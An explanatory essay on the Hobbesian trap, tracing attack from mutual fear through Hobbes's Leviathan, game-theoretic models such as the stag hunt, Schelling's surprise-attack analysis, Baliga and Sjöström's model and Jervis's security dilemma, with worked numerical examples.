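# The Hobbesian Trap: Hobbes, Schelling and Pinker on Attack from Fear

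## Hobbes's argument that fear makes peaceful people attack (1651)

A Hobbesian trap is a situation in which parties who prefer peace attack because each fears that the other will attack first and believes that waiting is more dangerous than war.

The name "Hobbesian trap" is recent, and the psychologist Steven Pinker did the most to spread it. The idea goes back to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), who set it out in a few paragraphs of *Leviathan*, a defence of absolute government published in 1651, at the end of the English civil wars. Hobbes wanted to show why people need a ruler, so he asked how they would live in what he called the state of nature, without a common power able to enforce peace. He answered that they would live at war, even if most of them did not want to.

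Hobbes had met a version of this idea in the Athenian historian Thucydides, whose *History of the Peloponnesian War* he translated from Greek and published in 1629. In Hobbes's translation, the "truest quarrel" between Athens and Sparta was the growth of Athenian power, which frightened the Spartans and "necessitated the war". The Athenians in Thucydides explain their own empire in a similar way, chiefly by fear, then by honour and last by profit. We don't know how much Hobbes took from this. *Hobbes, Thucydides, and conflict* (2020) quotes the scholar Schlatter, who thought that reading Thucydides confirmed or crystallised what Hobbes already believed.

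### The steps of chapter 13

Hobbes's argument in *Leviathan* starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. He grants that some are stronger or quicker than others, but holds that the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thinks people are even more equal in mind, and jokes that the proof is that everyone is content with his own share of wisdom. This equality matters to the argument because it makes everyone vulnerable. No one is strong enough to sleep safely, since even the weak can hope to take what they want.

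Hobbes argues that people with equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want. If two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other, mostly to stay alive and sometimes only for enjoyment. Hobbes gives the example of a man who plants, sows and builds. Others will probably band together to take his harvest, and perhaps his life or liberty too. Whoever drives him out then faces the same danger from others.

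Hobbes's word for this fear is "diffidence", which then meant distrust of others rather than shyness. When people distrust one another, he writes, there is "no way for any man to secure himself so reasonable as anticipation". Anticipation means subduing others, by force or trickery, before they can become a danger, and continuing until no one is powerful enough to pose a threat. He adds that this is no more than self-preservation requires.

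Pomona College's *The State of Nature*, a set of course notes, works through this reasoning with two people, A and B. Neither wants to fight, but A thinks that B may be afraid of him, and both know that surprise greatly improves an attacker's chances. So A has to consider striking first, if only to prevent an attack that B would make by mistake. B can reason the same way about A, and they end up fighting.

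Anticipation covers more than this example. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent, whereas a preventive attack forestalls a more distant danger. Mastering everyone within reach until no rival is left is mostly preventive, and so was Sparta's response to the growth of Athens. Striking early may also not always be prudent. Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, reports the philosopher Gregory Kavka's objection that an attacker marks himself as especially dangerous, and therefore as someone everyone else should eliminate first.

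Hobbes then adds that some people take pleasure in conquest and carry it further than their security requires. Others would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but he says they will not survive for long if they only defend themselves. One reason is that a conqueror adds the people he masters to his own strength, so a neighbour who stays the same size faces a larger opponent after every conquest and must expand too or perish. The other is that a stranger who might already attack from need or fear might now also attack because he enjoys it, and nobody can be certain who the natural aggressors are, as Piirimäe (2006) points out in *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan*. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström later turned Hobbes's remark about conquest into a formal model.

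Hobbes begins his sentence about the conquerors with "Also". Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, takes the word to mean that they are an additional reason for anticipation, which fear has already made necessary. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, go further and hold that Hobbes has derived war itself before the conquerors appear. That seems slightly too strong, because Hobbes has so far established only that attack is reasonable, and the word "war" does not occur in the chapter until several paragraphs later.

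Pomona College's notes suggest that fear could not start the process by itself, because people with nothing to gain from a fight would have little reason to expect one. Eggers reaches a similar view from Hobbes's text. He traces the general fear to contests over goods that both parties need to survive and cannot share, so that no peaceful outcome exists. These contests only have to happen sometimes for everyone to become wary, so a shortage in one district or one bad season would be enough. This reading, in which fear spreads and increases a danger that something else began, fits the order of Hobbes's paragraphs.

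### Three causes of quarrel, and war as weather

Hobbes names three principal causes of quarrel. Competition makes people invade for gain, diffidence makes them invade for safety, and glory makes them invade for reputation, over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion". Pinker uses the term "Hobbesian trap" for the second cause, diffidence. In *Gain, Fear and Glory*, a study of international politics, Martin Wight matches the three causes with the motives in Thucydides. He calls fear the prime motive and describes it as a rational apprehension of evil, not merely an emotion.

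In practice the causes overlap. A person who seems weak is a tempting target, so answering an insult can be a way to stay safe. Piirimäe distinguishes this defensive side of glory, which everyone shares, from the conqueror's pleasure in domination, which only some people feel. Someone watching two men fight over an insult could not easily tell whether they were fighting from pride or fear.

Hobbes defines war as the "known disposition" to fight during all the time when there is no assurance to the contrary, just as foul weather is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. A country where nobody has struck a blow for a year can therefore be at war. Without assurance, nobody farms, builds or trades, because the fruit of the work is uncertain, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". To readers who find this too dark, Hobbes replies that they lock their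 doors at night and their chests even at home, although they have laws and officers to protect them. He does not think they are wicked for doing so, and he says that the passions behind such acts are no sin.

### Two games

Since the 1960s philosophers have restated the argument in terms of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most of the discussion concerns two games. In both, each of two parties chooses whether to hold back or attack without knowing the other's choice. A higher number means a better result for the party making the choice.

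| Result for one party | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both attack | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back, the other attacks | 0 | 0 |
| It attacks, the other holds back | 2 | 4 |

Only the last row differs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a party does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. In the stag hunt, also called the assurance game, a party does better by doing the same as the other, whether that is attacking or holding back. Either peace or war can therefore last, because neither party gains by changing course alone.

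In the stag hunt, each party's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that the other side attacks. Holding back is worth 3 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p*, or 3 − 3*p*. Attacking is worth 2 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*, or 2 − *p*. Attacking is better when 2 − *p* > 3 − 3*p*, that is, when *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0.4, holding back is worth 1.8 and attacking 1.6. At *p* = 0.6, holding back is worth 1.2 and attacking 1.4. In the prisoner's dilemma, attacking is worth 4 − 3*p*, which is always 1 more than holding back, so expectations make no difference.

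The one-half threshold depends on the scores given to each outcome. Moehler uses different scores, and in his version a party should attack once it puts the chance of being attacked above one third. The threshold falls much further if being surprised is worse. If holding back against an attacker means death and scores −10 instead of 0, attacking becomes the better choice once *p* passes one twelfth, so even a small doubt about a peaceful-seeming neighbour can be enough.

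### Which game Hobbes described

David Gauthier, whose 1969 book *The Logic of Leviathan* began the modern debate, modelled the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma and, as Schaefer and Sohn relate, compared it with the problem of international disarmament. This model directly explains why everyone attacks, but it leaves out fear. Hobbes's modest people attack because they cannot know whether a neighbour is harmless, whereas players of a prisoner's dilemma would attack even a neighbour they knew was harmless.

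Jean Hampton kept the prisoner's dilemma but had the same people play it repeatedly, with no fixed end. Cooperation can then be rational, because a player who betrays another loses that player's goodwill in later rounds. Hampton attributed war to short-sighted players who do not see that they will meet again, or do not care. Schaefer and Sohn object that, on this account, violence breaks out only where fools are involved, which Hobbes never says. Moehler adds that even far-sighted people would hesitate to cooperate without assurance that others will too.

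Kavka also worked with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but his more lasting contribution to the debate is the terms "moderates", for people who would be content within modest bounds, and "dominators", for those who enjoy conquest. In the table's terms, moderates have the stag hunt's numbers and dominators have those of the prisoner's dilemma. Kavka sketched a game with both types in an unpublished 1989 manuscript, and *Why We Can't All Just Get Along* (Dodds and Shoemaker 2002) defended it as the best match for Hobbes. A dominator attacks in any case, so a moderate who knows he faces one must attack too.

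More often the moderate does not know whether a stranger is a dominator. Suppose that one stranger in five is. If every other moderate held back, the chance of an attack would be 0.2, well below one half, and the moderate should hold back too. But the other moderates are making the same calculation, and if more than three in eight of them attack from fear, the total chance passes one half and the rest should attack as well. Eggers thinks that moderates will not stop to calculate these odds. He argues that because they could die, they will pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table that option is attack, whose worst outcome is 1, compared with 0 for holding back.

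Michael Moehler leaves out the dominators and models the state of nature as a pure assurance game, or stag hunt. His case rests on the laws of nature, the rules of reason that Hobbes sets out after chapter 13. One of them tells a man to lay down his right to all things if others are willing to do the same ("when others are so too"), since otherwise he would only "expose himself to prey". This rule is good evidence for a stag hunt, because a player with the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma would keep his right to everything even after others had given up theirs. Schaefer and Sohn point out two weaknesses in the model. Hobbes says explicitly that conquerors exist, and the game allows peace as well as war, while Hobbes meant to prove that war must come.

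Later models try to close that gap, but they differ over how many dominators are needed for war. According to Schaefer and Sohn's survey, war is certain in Hun Chung's model if a substantial share of people are dominators, or if people value their lives almost without limit. In Peter Vanderschraaf's computer simulations, a tiny share of dominators is enough, but peace survives if there are none. Schaefer and Sohn's own model produces war without any dominators. People in it are uncertain how much others care about having more than their neighbours, so fear still depends on some rivalry.

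Hobbes's text best fits a population of mostly moderates and some dominators, with no reliable way to tell them apart. Arash Abizadeh (2011), in *Hobbes on the Causes of War*, rejects this framing. He argues that the primary source of Hobbesian war is disagreement, because people read contempt into it and their anger can then override their self-interest. He treats scarcity and the ruthless pursuit of survival as secondary. Hobbes does list "a different opinion" among the trifles people fight over, and Abizadeh's view makes sense for a writer who had watched his country fight about religion and the constitution. It accounts less well for the passage on anticipation, where Hobbes derives attack from the need for safety and mentions no insult. Someone who accepts Abizadeh's ranking of the causes can still accept that passage as a description of the trap.

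### The common power, and kings who have none above them

Hobbes's remedy is a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe. Promises alone are not enough, since "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word"; people keep them because they fear the consequences of breaking them. The remedy therefore also relies on fear, but of the ruler rather than of one's neighbours.

Suppose the ruler punishes every attack by subtracting 2 from the attacker's payoff in the table. In the prisoner's dilemma, attacking a peaceful neighbour now brings 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 for leaving him alone. Meeting an attack with an attack brings −1, which is less than the 0 for not attacking back. Restraint becomes the better choice in every case, for both dominators and moderates. A moderate also has less to fear, because he knows that his neighbour faces the same penalty.

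Rulers have no such power over them. Hobbes describes kings as living in "the state and posture of gladiators", with weapons pointing and eyes fixed on one another, forts and guns on their frontiers, and spies among their neighbours. By his definition this is war, but he denies that it causes the misery individuals would suffer without a ruler, because kings "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects". A man alone cannot guard his door while he ploughs his field, but a kingdom can put garrisons on the border while the farmers behind it work. This reasoning holds only as long as the garrisons can keep an enemy away from the fields.

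*Are Hobbesian States as Passionate as Hobbesian Individuals?* (2023) collects passages showing that, for Hobbes, fear can lead sovereigns either to attack or to keep the peace. In *Leviathan*, cities and kingdoms enlarge their dominions because they fear invasion. In a later dialogue on English law, he allows that mutual fear may keep nations quiet for a time, until one of them sees an advantage.

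## Schelling's model of mutual fear, and how it was completed (1958–2011)

The American economist Thomas Schelling opened *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) with a householder who hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, and so may shoot first. The householder can work this out, and the burglar can work out that he has. Schelling wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, and reprinted it as chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

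Schelling was thinking of the United States and the Soviet Union, each of which could hope to destroy much of the other's nuclear force by striking without warning. Hobbes had explained why modest people attack partly by the presence of others who enjoy conquest. Schelling wanted to know whether fear could lead to an attack without such people. He supposed that each side was slightly tempted to strike first, but not enough to act on it. He then asked whether reasoning of the form "he thinks we think he'll attack" could increase that temptation until two rational players, who both understood their predicament, attacked.

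Schelling saw the same structure in a business partnership, where each partner might run off with the joint assets and suspects the other of considering it. It also appears in a gang under police pressure, whose members may inform on the others for fear of being killed to keep them quiet.

Schelling's first attempt at a model failed quickly. He listed the chance that the burglar wants to shoot, the chance that the burglar thinks the householder wants to, the chance that the burglar thinks the householder thinks the burglar wants to, and so on without end. Each number was a separate guess, unconnected to the others, so he could extend the list only by making more guesses.

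### A game with a known risk

Schelling then gave each side a single number, *P*, the chance that it will attack when it should not. The cause might be irrationality, an accident, or a secret preference for war. Both sides know both numbers. The results have these values for each side:

| Result for one side | Value |
|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 1 |
| It surprises the other | 0.5 |
| Both attack | 0 |
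| The other surprises it | −0.5 |

This is a stag hunt, since peace is better than even a successful surprise attack. Suppose that *P* is 0.2 for each side. If both choose restraint, the chance that neither attacks by mistake is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Each side is as likely to surprise the other by mistake as to be surprised, so those gains and losses cancel, and restraint is worth 0.64. A side that chooses to attack instead achieves surprise eight times in ten, which is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Peace holds because attacking is worth less than restraint.

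Now suppose that *P* is 0.8 for each side. Restraint on both sides produces peace only 4% of the time and is worth 0.04. Attacking is worth 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, so both attack.

Let *h* be the value of a successful surprise attack and −*h* the value of suffering one. A side that holds back gets 1 with probability 1 − *P* and loses *h* with probability *P*. A side that attacks gets *h* with probability 1 − *P*, and otherwise gets nothing. Restraint is better when (1 − *P*) − *Ph* > (1 − *P*)*h*, which simplifies to *P* < 1 − *h*. The limit between these cases is therefore 0.5 when *h* is 0.5. If surprise were worth 0.9, almost as much as peace, a 10% risk would be enough to start a war.

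Schelling's burglar is far better known than the result of this calculation, which was not the one he had set out to find. Fear does not build up by degrees in this game. Either the known risk of a mistaken attack is enough by itself to justify attacking, or neither side chooses to attack. If each side has a 49% chance of attacking by mistake, the chance stays at 49% because neither attacks deliberately. At 51%, both attack for certain. When both players can see that the risk is too small to justify an attack, neither has to fear that the other will attack in self-defence, so the longer chain of guesses never starts.

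One dangerous side is enough to start the war. If the first side's *P* is 0.8 and the second's is 0.2, the second side gets 0.1 from attacking and −0.14 from restraint, so it attacks. The first side would prefer peace, which is worth 0.46 to it, compared with 0.4 for attacking. But it can predict that the second side will attack, so it attacks too.

Schelling also tried a version in which the players take turns, and each turn stands for one more round of "he thinks I think". The result was again all or nothing.

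Peace below the limit depends on two generous assumptions, that each player knows exactly how dangerous the other is and that each trusts the other to choose peace whenever it is best for both. The first is doubtful when a householder meets a burglar in the dark and doesn't know what sort of burglar he is. Schelling admits that the second is doubtful if peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack.

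### Nerves, votes and warning systems

Schelling could recover his spiral by assuming that the householder and the burglar each become more likely to fire as they grow more frightened. The householder's fear makes his hand shake, the burglar sees it and tenses up, and this frightens the householder more. The chance of a shot rises with each step. But neither man chooses whether to fire, so this model does not explain how rational players would behave.

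A group that decides by vote comes closer. Its members may disagree about how much danger justifies an attack, and the result may depend on who is absent that day. As the danger grows, more members vote to attack, and a majority for war becomes more likely. A rival that also decides by vote will respond to that likelihood, even though every voter on both sides is calm and consistent.

Schelling worked out a third case, the warning system, in much more detail. A radar crew can mistake a bomber for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and launch a "retaliation" against an attack that never happened. With a given amount of money and equipment, a crew that guards more carefully against the first error will make the second more often. A government that becomes more afraid of surprise will therefore tell its crews to act on less evidence, which makes an accidental war more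 likely. The other government, now in greater danger, does the same.

This is a multiplier, a term Schelling knew from his training in the 1940s as a follower of the economist John Maynard Keynes. In Keynes's theory, it describes how one person's extra spending becomes another's income, part of which that person then spends. Suppose that each side raises its risk of attacking by half of any rise in the other's. If one side's risk goes up by 1 percentage point, the other's goes up by 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the first side's, then 0.0625, and so on. The first side's total increase is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.25), or about 1.33 points. If each side matched nine tenths of the other's rise, the total would be about 5.3 points. If each matched all of it, the increases would never level off. Schelling's condition for stability is that the product of the two rates of response is less than 1.

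The spiral can also reverse. A government on higher alert is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake would leave the attacker worse off. Schelling found that in some cases its rival would therefore do better to become more cautious.

The players in this model are rational in a limited sense, because each adjusts its own system to the danger it sees at the moment without predicting how the other will respond. Schelling thought they might do no better with foresight, because they could end up at the same point if each had to choose its setting once, without seeing the other's choice. Both would prefer less sensitive systems. If the two sides were equally likely to attack deliberately, and victory in war was worth no more than peace, both would even prefer no warning systems. But an agreement to that effect would be nearly impossible to check, since the setting that matters is how long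 an officer will wait to be sure. Legal damages would also be no remedy for a breach that led to nuclear war.

### Making it safe to wait

Neither government can observe how willing the other is to hold off attacking, so Schelling looked for measures that each could see. Both could spend more on warning systems that give fewer false alarms and miss fewer attacks, and the richer side might benefit from paying for the poorer side's system.

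A side can also gain by visibly limiting its own power to surprise. Suppose its rival has a 60% chance of attacking by mistake and its own chance is 20%. With the values in the table, it will attack, its rival will foresee this, and both will get 0. If the same side could not surprise its rival even when it tried, attacking would gain it nothing, both would hold back, and it would get 0.08. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

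In chapter 10 of the book, Schelling gives most weight to second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. He uses the analogy of two gunfighters in a Western. They are equal in that each can kill the other, but the one who draws first lives, so both are in a hurry. If each could be sure of living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would have a reason to draw. In his account, a "balance of terror" is stable only when neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back. In the terms of his earlier game, secure forces reduce *h*, the value of a successful surprise attack. If *h* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the risk that each side can tolerate rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

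By this reasoning, a missile that can destroy only cities is defensive, because its owner gains nothing by firing it first, whereas an accurate missile aimed at other missiles tempts its owner to strike early. Schelling thought that the US Navy had to search hard for ways to detect submarines while hoping that no such ways existed. He described the populations of both countries as hostages, like those whom distrustful rulers once exchanged to guarantee a bargain.

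More missiles can also be safer than fewer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to punish an attack, and each missile fired at it has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, an enemy needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. An enemy that cheated on a treaty to build enough missiles for such an attack would therefore need a much larger secret programme if the treaty allowed 800 missiles each than if it allowed 200. Schelling warned that the example was too simple to justify an arms race, but it shows that disarmament could make a first strike easier.

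Secure weapons would not stop every false alarm. Schelling quotes the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who imagined meteors appearing on Soviet radar. Soviet bombers take off, American bombers take off in response, and the two fleets notice each other over the Arctic and conclude that the attack is real. Both governments would then badly want to prove that they were not attacking, but their word would not be enough. Schelling suggested that they prepare ways to prove it beforehand, for instance by flying their aircraft where the other side's radar could watch them turn back. He saw this as different from catching a cheat, because here the suspected side wants the inspection to succeed.

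In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), an essay first published in 1960, Schelling argued that the two governments shared an interest in making a first strike less advantageous, even if they thoroughly distrusted each other. He also argued that pretending to trust each other might make that interest harder to see.

His remedy has a drawback for allies. If neither superpower can disarm the other, an American threat to answer an invasion of a third country with all-out nuclear war becomes hard to believe. Schelling accepted this but replied that limited retaliation would become easier to believe, because the other side would be less likely to mistake it for the start of an all-out attack.

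### Was it a prisoner's dilemma?

S. M. Amadae, a historian of game theory, reads Schelling differently. In *Assurance* (2015), she writes that he used a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side likes supremacy best, to defend mutual assured destruction, the policy under which each superpower deters the other by being able to destroy it in return. In *Deterrence* (2015), she adds that he first assumed both sides wanted to coexist, but concluded that the prisoner's dilemma was the more accurate model because the stakes were high and the two sides were uncertain about each other.

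The values in chapter 9 do not fit a preference for supremacy, because a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, half as much as peace. A prisoner's dilemma does appear once the known risk passes the limit on both sides, as at *P* = 0.8. Schelling also uses the term for the choice of warning systems, where each side's extra caution makes both less safe. So Amadae is right that uncertainty can turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. But in the chapter the game can also change back, because restraint becomes the best choice again if the risk of mistakes or the reward for surprise falls. Reducing the risk of mistakes, for example with better radar, would not change the choice of players who preferred supremacy.

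### Hidden costs bring back the spiral

Schelling's original question remained partly open because he had produced a spiral with nervous players, divided voters and adjustable radar, but not with two single-minded players whose only choice is whether to attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, produce a spiral in this case by dropping the assumption that each side knows how dangerous the other is.

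In their model, two leaders choose at the same time whether to attack or hold back. A leader who attacks loses *c*. This amount differs between leaders, and each leader knows only their own. A leader who attacks a peaceful neighbour also gains *m*, and one who holds back while the neighbour attacks loses *d*, which is larger than *m*. If both hold back, both get 0. Leaders whose *c* is below *m* attack in any case, those whose *c* is above *d* never do, and those in between want to do whatever the other does.

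Suppose that costs are spread evenly from 0 to some maximum *C*, and that a leader expects the other to attack if the other's cost is below *x*. The chance of that is *x*/*C*. Holding back then loses *d* × *x*/*C* on average, while attacking brings *m* × (1 − *x*/*C*) − *c*. Attacking is better for every leader whose cost is below a new cutoff:

cutoff = *m* + (*x*/*C*)(*d* − *m*)

If *m* = 0.3, *d* = 4 and *C* = 3, only leaders with costs below 0.3, one in ten, are committed aggressors. A leader whose cost is 0.5 would hold back if he were sure his neighbour would too, but there is a 10% chance that the neighbour is an aggressor. Holding back loses him 0.4 on average and attacking loses him only 0.23, so he attacks. Everyone can work this out, which gives leaders with slightly higher costs a reason to attack as well. The table shows each round of this reasoning, both for this population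 and for one in which costs run up to 5.

| Round of reasoning | Cutoff, *C* = 3 | Share attacking | Cutoff, *C* = 5 | Share attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 10% | 0.30 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 22% | 0.52 | 10% |
| 3 | 1.13 | 38% | 0.69 | 14% |
| 4 | 1.69 | 56% | 0.81 | 16% |
| 5 | 2.38 | 79% | 0.90 | 18% |
| 6 | above 3 | 100% | 0.96 | 19% |
| End | above 3 | 100% | 1.15 | 23% |

With *C* = 3, the cutoff rises above the highest cost any leader has, so everyone attacks, though nine in ten would have held back if they had been sure the other leader would. With *C* = 5, a fifth of leaders have costs above 4 and never attack. The spiral slows and stops when about 23% attack, nearly four times the share of committed aggressors.

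This is the same multiplier as in Schelling's radar model, but without the radar. When *C* is 5, each additional percentage point of expected attackers frightens another 0.74 of a point into attacking, so an initial 6% grows to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.74), or about 23%. When *C* is 3, each point adds another 1.23, so the share grows until everyone attacks. Breaking points vary here, as they did among Schelling's voters, so fear can lead one group after another to attack. In his game, all players with the same known risk had the same breaking point and crossed it together. Each leader still makes a definite choice, but the neighbour can only estimate it.

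The spiral starts with committed aggressors. If *m* were 0, there would be none, and peace could last. But if *C* is 3 and *m* is 0.03, only one leader in a hundred is a committed aggressor, and everyone still ends up attacking.

When *C* = 5, the spiral stops because some leaders would not attack even if they were certain that the other side was about to strike. This assumption is also rather demanding, since few governments facing an invasion would hold back. It is more plausible for milder choices, such as whether to buy more weapons or send troops into a disputed area, which Baliga and Sjöström also intend the model to cover.

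Talk can break the spiral if committed aggressors are rare enough. Leaders who are fairly tough, but not committed to attack, then have a reason to reveal themselves by sending a hawkish message, because they badly want to know what the other leader will do. Once they have set themselves apart, the peaceable leaders have less to fear from one another. But an extremist who wants a war, and who knows that his own country's leader is wavering, can make the spiral worse by staging a public provocation that leads each leader to expect the other to attack. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped to set off the second Palestinian uprising.

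## The security dilemma of Herz and Jervis, and tests of attack from fear (1950 onward)

In international relations, the political scientist John Herz described a similar idea, which he named the "security dilemma", in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He was writing about a world split between two powers with atom bombs, but he thought the problem was as old as human society. Wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that the others will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, so they gather more power too, which starts what Herz called "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation."

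The English historian Herbert Butterfield published a lecture on the same predicament in the same year, *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*. He argued that people at war see only the enemy's sins, while historians who return to the conflict much later often find two sides that were each half right, caught in a situation that set them against each other. *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026), an essay on the QOSHE site, collects the passages in which he calls the fear between such states "Hobbesian" and says that it can persuade even governments anxious to avoid war that war is inevitable. Butterfield thought that ordinary greed and wilfulness on both sides also contributed, though he did not assume a criminal on either.

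Booth and Wheeler (2008) explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* that Herz traced the fear to the division of humanity into separate groups, whereas Butterfield traced it to the limits of what people can know about one another. A government knows that it means no harm and cannot quite believe that anyone else doubts it. Butterfield saw no prospect that statesmen would overcome this, but Herz disagreed, according to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, a study of Herz's thought.

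### Spirals and appeasement

The American political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea in detail in his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) and in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). His basic game is the stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts the others will go for the rabbit. Jervis uses staying at one's post to represent disarming and chasing the rabbit to represent arming.

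He found a real case of this ranking in a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would.

Jervis thought that states face difficulties that the hunters do not. A government cannot bind its successors, so a neighbour that is peaceful now may not stay peaceful. A state may also want to control land beyond its borders to protect its supplies or keep enemies at a distance. And many of the things a state does to become safer make others less safe, which is the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on his windows without alarming his neighbours, but Britain before the First World War needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy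 strong enough for that could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, whether or not Britain wanted to.

The dilemma gets worse when governments don't notice it. A government that thinks its peaceful intentions are obvious will conclude that anyone who objects to its weapons must have hostile plans. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO, the Western military alliance. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that thought the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) finds the same mistake in a NATO video that answered Russian "myths" by pointing out that the alliance is defensive. Even if that is true, the article argues, Russia may have reason to find NATO's expansion threatening.

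In the 1976 book, Jervis contrasted two accounts of how wars start. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call them the spiral model and the deterrence model. In both, a government misjudges its opponent and wrongly expects its policy to make the opponent comply. In the spiral model, threats meant to restrain a fearful opponent frighten it into arming or fighting. In the deterrence model, concessions meant to satisfy an aggressor encourage it to demand more. The two models therefore imply opposite policies, reassurance for a frightened state and firm resistance to an aggressor.

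Either policy can be disastrous with the wrong opponent. Jervis thought Britain in the 1930s was too ready to blame conflict on a spiral of mutual fear. Many in Britain believed that skilful conciliation could have prevented the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis says this policy would have suited a Germany content with its borders, but that it "helped destroy Europe".

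### When the dilemma is severe

Jervis opened his discussion of remedies by asking why, if all this is true, "are we not all dead?" Part of his answer is that states are harder to destroy than people. In the first section's stag hunt, attacking became the better choice once the chance of being attacked passed one half. If a party that was attacked while holding back got 0.9 instead of 0, attacking would become the better choice only once that chance passed about 91%. Jervis adds that a state this resilient no longer has to choose at the same moment as its rival, but can wait to see what the rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, protected by the sea, could ignore small upheavals on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs before trouble reached it.

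Jervis's better-known answer rests on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he divides into questions about money and timing.

The question about money is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose one side spends an extra $100 million. If offsetting a dollar costs 50 cents, the rival responds with $50 million, the first side answers with $25 million, and the responses keep shrinking until the two sides have added about $133 million and $67 million. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.20, the responses are $120 million, then $144 million, and keep growing. Schelling's warning systems follow the same arithmetic, with alerts instead of budgets.

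Jervis's question about timing is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces each side already has. He cites Schelling's chapter on surprise attack for this idea of a first-strike advantage. He thought the cost of defence mainly affects arms races, while the reward for striking first affects what happens in a crisis.

Geography and technology largely decide both. Oceans, mountains and wide rivers help the defender, who can stay put while the attacker crosses a few men at a time. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours', which would slow an invader's supplies, and Russia's own if it invaded a neighbour. Treaties can also make attack harder. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii, so neither country could easily attack the other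 at home.

The second variable is whether other states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming them, and they get warning when a state starts buying offensive arms. Booth and Wheeler doubt that the distinction holds in practice. A shield is defensive, but it also lets a swordsman attack more safely. Critics of American missile defence make this argument, since a system that could stop only a few missiles might still stop those left after an American first strike. Jervis also calls a system that protects a state's own cities offensive, because it frees that state to attack. Like Schelling, he treats missiles that threaten only cities as defensive.

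The two variables together give four cases.

| Advantage | Can others tell defensive arms from offensive? | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No | Arms races, and pressure to strike first in a crisis | Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it |
| Defence | No | A milder dilemma, which careful governments can manage | Most of history, when armies that could attack supplemented fortifications |
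| Attack | Yes | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Missile submarines on both sides, if each could easily find the other's (hypothetical) |
| Defence | Yes | Peaceful states are safe, and aggressors give themselves away | Missile submarines that neither side can find |

Jervis admits that no historical case fits the first row completely, and that the European powers got through several crises before 1914 without war. His nuclear example for that row is two sides with vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. He thinks the 1950s came close to this, and would have been more dangerous if the leaders had understood their position, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. But both sides later understood the logic better and replaced their vulnerable weapons as a result.

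### From arming to attacking

The security dilemma differs from the Hobbesian trap in what people do and why, although Pinker treats the two as the same thing. In the dilemma, a government typically arms, finds an ally or puts its forces on alert. The harm to others is a side effect that it might be glad to avoid, and the result may be nothing worse than an arms race that leaves both sides poorer and more suspicious. In the trap, one side strikes first and intends the harm, because it hopes to disable the other side before that side can attack.

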